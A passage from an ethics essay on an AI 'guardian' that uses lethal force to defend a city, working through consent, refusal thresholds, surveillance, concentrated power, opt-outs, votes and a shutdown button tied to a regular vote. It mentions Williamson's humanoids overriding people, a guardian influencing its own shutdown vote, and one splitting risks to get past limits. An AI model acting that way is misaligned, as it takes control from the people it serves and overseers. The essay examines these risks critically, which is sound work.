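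Other designers might allow lesser-evil justifications. Suppose they let the guardian kill one bystander for every five people it saves, Parry's illustrative ratio. An enemy is about to kill all one million residents of the city, and stopping him will kill about 1,000 bystanders outside it. By Parry's group test, the guardian must save at least 5,000 people who have not refused. The defence would therefore remain permissible even if 995,000 residents, or 99.5 per cent, refused.

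In a real city, refusals could never reach that limit. If one resident in a hundred is a small child, there are 10,000 children who have not refused, twice as many people as the guardian needs.

Refusals matter more when the defence endangers the people who refuse. Suppose it exposes each of them to a 10 per cent risk of death, and the guardian counts that risk as it would count a risk to bystanders, as Bowen recommends. If *r* is the number of people who refuse, defence is permissible only if

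1,000,000 − *r* ≥ 5(1,000 + 0.1*r*)

The limit falls to about 663,000 refusals, or 66 per cent. If the non-refusers run the same risk, the guardian can expect to save only nine in ten of them, and the limit is about 64 per cent. The table shows how the limit changes with the harm to innocent people, assuming the defence does not endanger the non-refusers.

| Expected bystander deaths | Risk of death for each refuser | Share of the million who may refuse |
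|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | None | Nobody. One refusal makes the defence impermissible. |
| 100,000 | None | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | None | 99.5% |
| None | None | Everyone except one person |

So the more precise a defender is, the less refusals restrain it, because a defender that harms only the attacker can justify that harm by the benefit to a single person who hasn't refused. This is an inference from Parry's and Bowen's rules, and neither of them draws it. If all million residents validly refused, the guardian would have to hold its fire, unless preventing a million murders is a good enough reason by itself, which Parry leaves open.

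In a single attack this seems right, because the one resident who wants to live survives and the others come to no harm. But some people may have hoped that their refusals would keep armed drones from killing on their behalf. Better aim would make those refusals nearly useless, even if no one had changed their mind. A strict ban on killing bystanders would not help these people, because a guardian under that ban would act only when it expected no innocent deaths, which is when refusals have the least force.

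A precise guardian must identify attackers correctly as well as shoot accurately. If it kills 10,000 supposed attackers a year and is right about 99 per cent of them, it kills 100 innocent people. It must also wait until people are liable. If it killed a man because it predicted that he would buy a saw next week, it would be killing someone who had not yet threatened anybody.

A ban on *any* risk of killing an innocent person would keep the drones on the ground. Barrington therefore proposes that a system estimate the expected seriousness of the violations an act might involve and round the result, so that the risk of driving to the supermarket rounds to zero. He prefers this to ignoring small probabilities, which would treat a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equally small risk of killing a billion.

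He also notices that a system could split one forbidden risk into many small ones, and suggests making the rounding finer as the system takes more risks. A guardian on daily patrol would split its risks this way unintentionally. If each intervention has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a refuser, 1,000 interventions will kill one on average, even though each risk alone might round to zero. The guardian therefore needs to track its cumulative risk.

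### Burdens that begin before any attack

The rescuer at the lift arrives during the attack and can leave when it is over, but a guardian has to be there beforehand. It must watch the lifts to catch the man with the saw in time, and to tell him from a repairman, it must know something about who is supposed to be there. Its cameras therefore film the pacifist every day, even if no one ever attacks him.

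He may have refused only to have people killed for his sake, but that does not mean he has agreed to the cameras. If he objects to them too, Bowen's reasoning implies that the guardian cannot justify filming him on the grounds of his own safety. The safety of people who want protection might justify it. But the formula counts only deaths, so it wrongly leaves out any harm done by watching 995,000 unwilling people.

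Bajgar and Horenovsky treat privacy as part of human rights, and they accept that most rights can sometimes give way to other rights or to the public interest. They would give human rights priority by default, with exceptions set by clear rules written in advance or by a public authority with the legitimacy to decide. An AI guardian should therefore not decide for itself how much privacy people should give up for its protection.

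The other burden is concentrated power. A system that can stop every attacker in a city can also stop anyone else, so a mayor might use it to break a strike, or a fault might turn it on the residents. If there were a 1 per cent chance that it would one day kill the whole city, every refuser would face a 1 per cent risk of death that she had declined. The table suggests that the defence would still be permissible if about 95 per cent of residents refused. But that figure depends on counting a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody as no worse than killing one resident in a hundred for certain, and many people would think losing the entire city much worse.

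The American writer Jack Williamson described a similar danger in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, take over from the police and the banks, and soon forbid anything dangerous. They watch everyone closely and operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor, who had designed them so that nobody could exploit them, tries to stop them but fails, and after the humanoids operate on him too, he announces that he is happy.

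A guardian that respected rights would not operate on anyone's brain, and Williamson's humanoids mostly protect people from their own choices, not from murderers. But the inventor's problem would remain, because refusing protection achieves little in practice if nobody can make the protector obey. Parry argues that a protest can weaken the justification for a policy even when the people in charge ignore it, but that would not have helped anyone in Williamson's town.

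### Opt-outs, votes and requests

One remedy is to let each resident opt out. An AI could question thousands of people in private, which an air force cannot do, and ask each of them exactly what they are refusing. Bowen mentions people who are more cautious about risk and people who want their country to solve its own problems. The first group might accept a safer defence, and the second might object to a foreign guardian but not a local one.

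How a defender treats people who don't answer can matter more than how it treats those who refuse. Suppose that all the residents are competent adults, of whom 300,000 accept protection, 100,000 refuse and 600,000 never reply. The defence will kill 1,000 bystanders and expose everyone who has not accepted protection to a 10 per cent risk of death. Under Parry's wording of the consent requirement, silence is not refusal, so the guardian may count 900,000 lives and needs only 55,000, which permits the defence. Under Bowen's wording, if silence is not consent, the guardian may count only 300,000 lives and needs 355,000, so the defence is forbidden.

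An opt-out also requires a register of refusers. A murderer who saw it would know whom he could attack without facing a drone, so the city would have to keep it secret. Unless the refusers wore some kind of tag, the cameras would have to recognise them to leave them alone.

A vote on whether to have a guardian at all is a better way to handle surveillance and concentrated power. A street camera films everyone in the street, so residents have to decide together whether to allow it, although four pacifists may not vote to let the fifth person in the lift die. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* quotes Yitzhak Benbaji's claim that groups on whose behalf a war is fought are "entitled to veto the war". Letting residents veto a guardian in advance would likewise give them a say before its burdens begin.

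They also need to be able to change their minds, especially as children who never voted grow up under the system. Barrington describes an AI that would prefer to keep running but has an absolute duty not to interfere with its shutdown button and another to comply when someone presses it. The city could connect that button to a regular vote. As with other absolute duties, this works only if the designers leave no loopholes, such as a way for the guardian to influence the vote.

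A third remedy is to ban unrequested force, so that the guardian acts only when a threatened person asks. This resembles OpenAI's rule that a model must stay within the scope its user has agreed to. The ban fully protects the refusal of a pacifist who is alone in the lift, and a system that waits for calls needs fewer cameras. But if somebody else in the lift asks for help, the guardian may still shoot.

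All three remedies can leave people who want to be saved undefended. Suppose that 700,000 residents validly refuse protection and the other 300,000 want it. If the dangers are the same as before, the guardian again needs 355,000 people who have not refused, so it must not intervene, and all one million die. Bowen accepts this result in smaller cases.

That is harder to accept here, because standing aside spares the refusers a 10 per cent risk of death only by leaving them to certain death. The refusers chose that outcome, but it would also kill 300,000 people who did not. The result also depends on the illustrative five-to-one ratio. If the guardian had to save four people for each innocent person it killed, it would need only 284,000 non-refusers and could save the city. Nobody should build a ratio into a real system without a much better argument for it.

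A vote can leave people who want protection without it, even when nobody would die in the defence. If 60 per cent of the city rejects the guardian, the other 400,000 residents lose its protection. Letting a majority decide this is easier to justify than letting it decide whether to shoot a particular attacker, because the guardian's cameras would burden everybody and the 400,000 could still call the police. If the police cannot protect them, the majority's dislike of cameras is a much weaker reason to deny them a guardian.

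The ban on unrequested force is hardest to justify when the victim cannot ask for help, as with a sleeping woman or a baby. Adults could leave a standing request, and parents could make one for their children, but that would not help a baby whose parents never made one or are the attackers. A better rule would require a request only from people who can make one, and would treat everyone else as Bowen treats people who cannot give or refuse consent.
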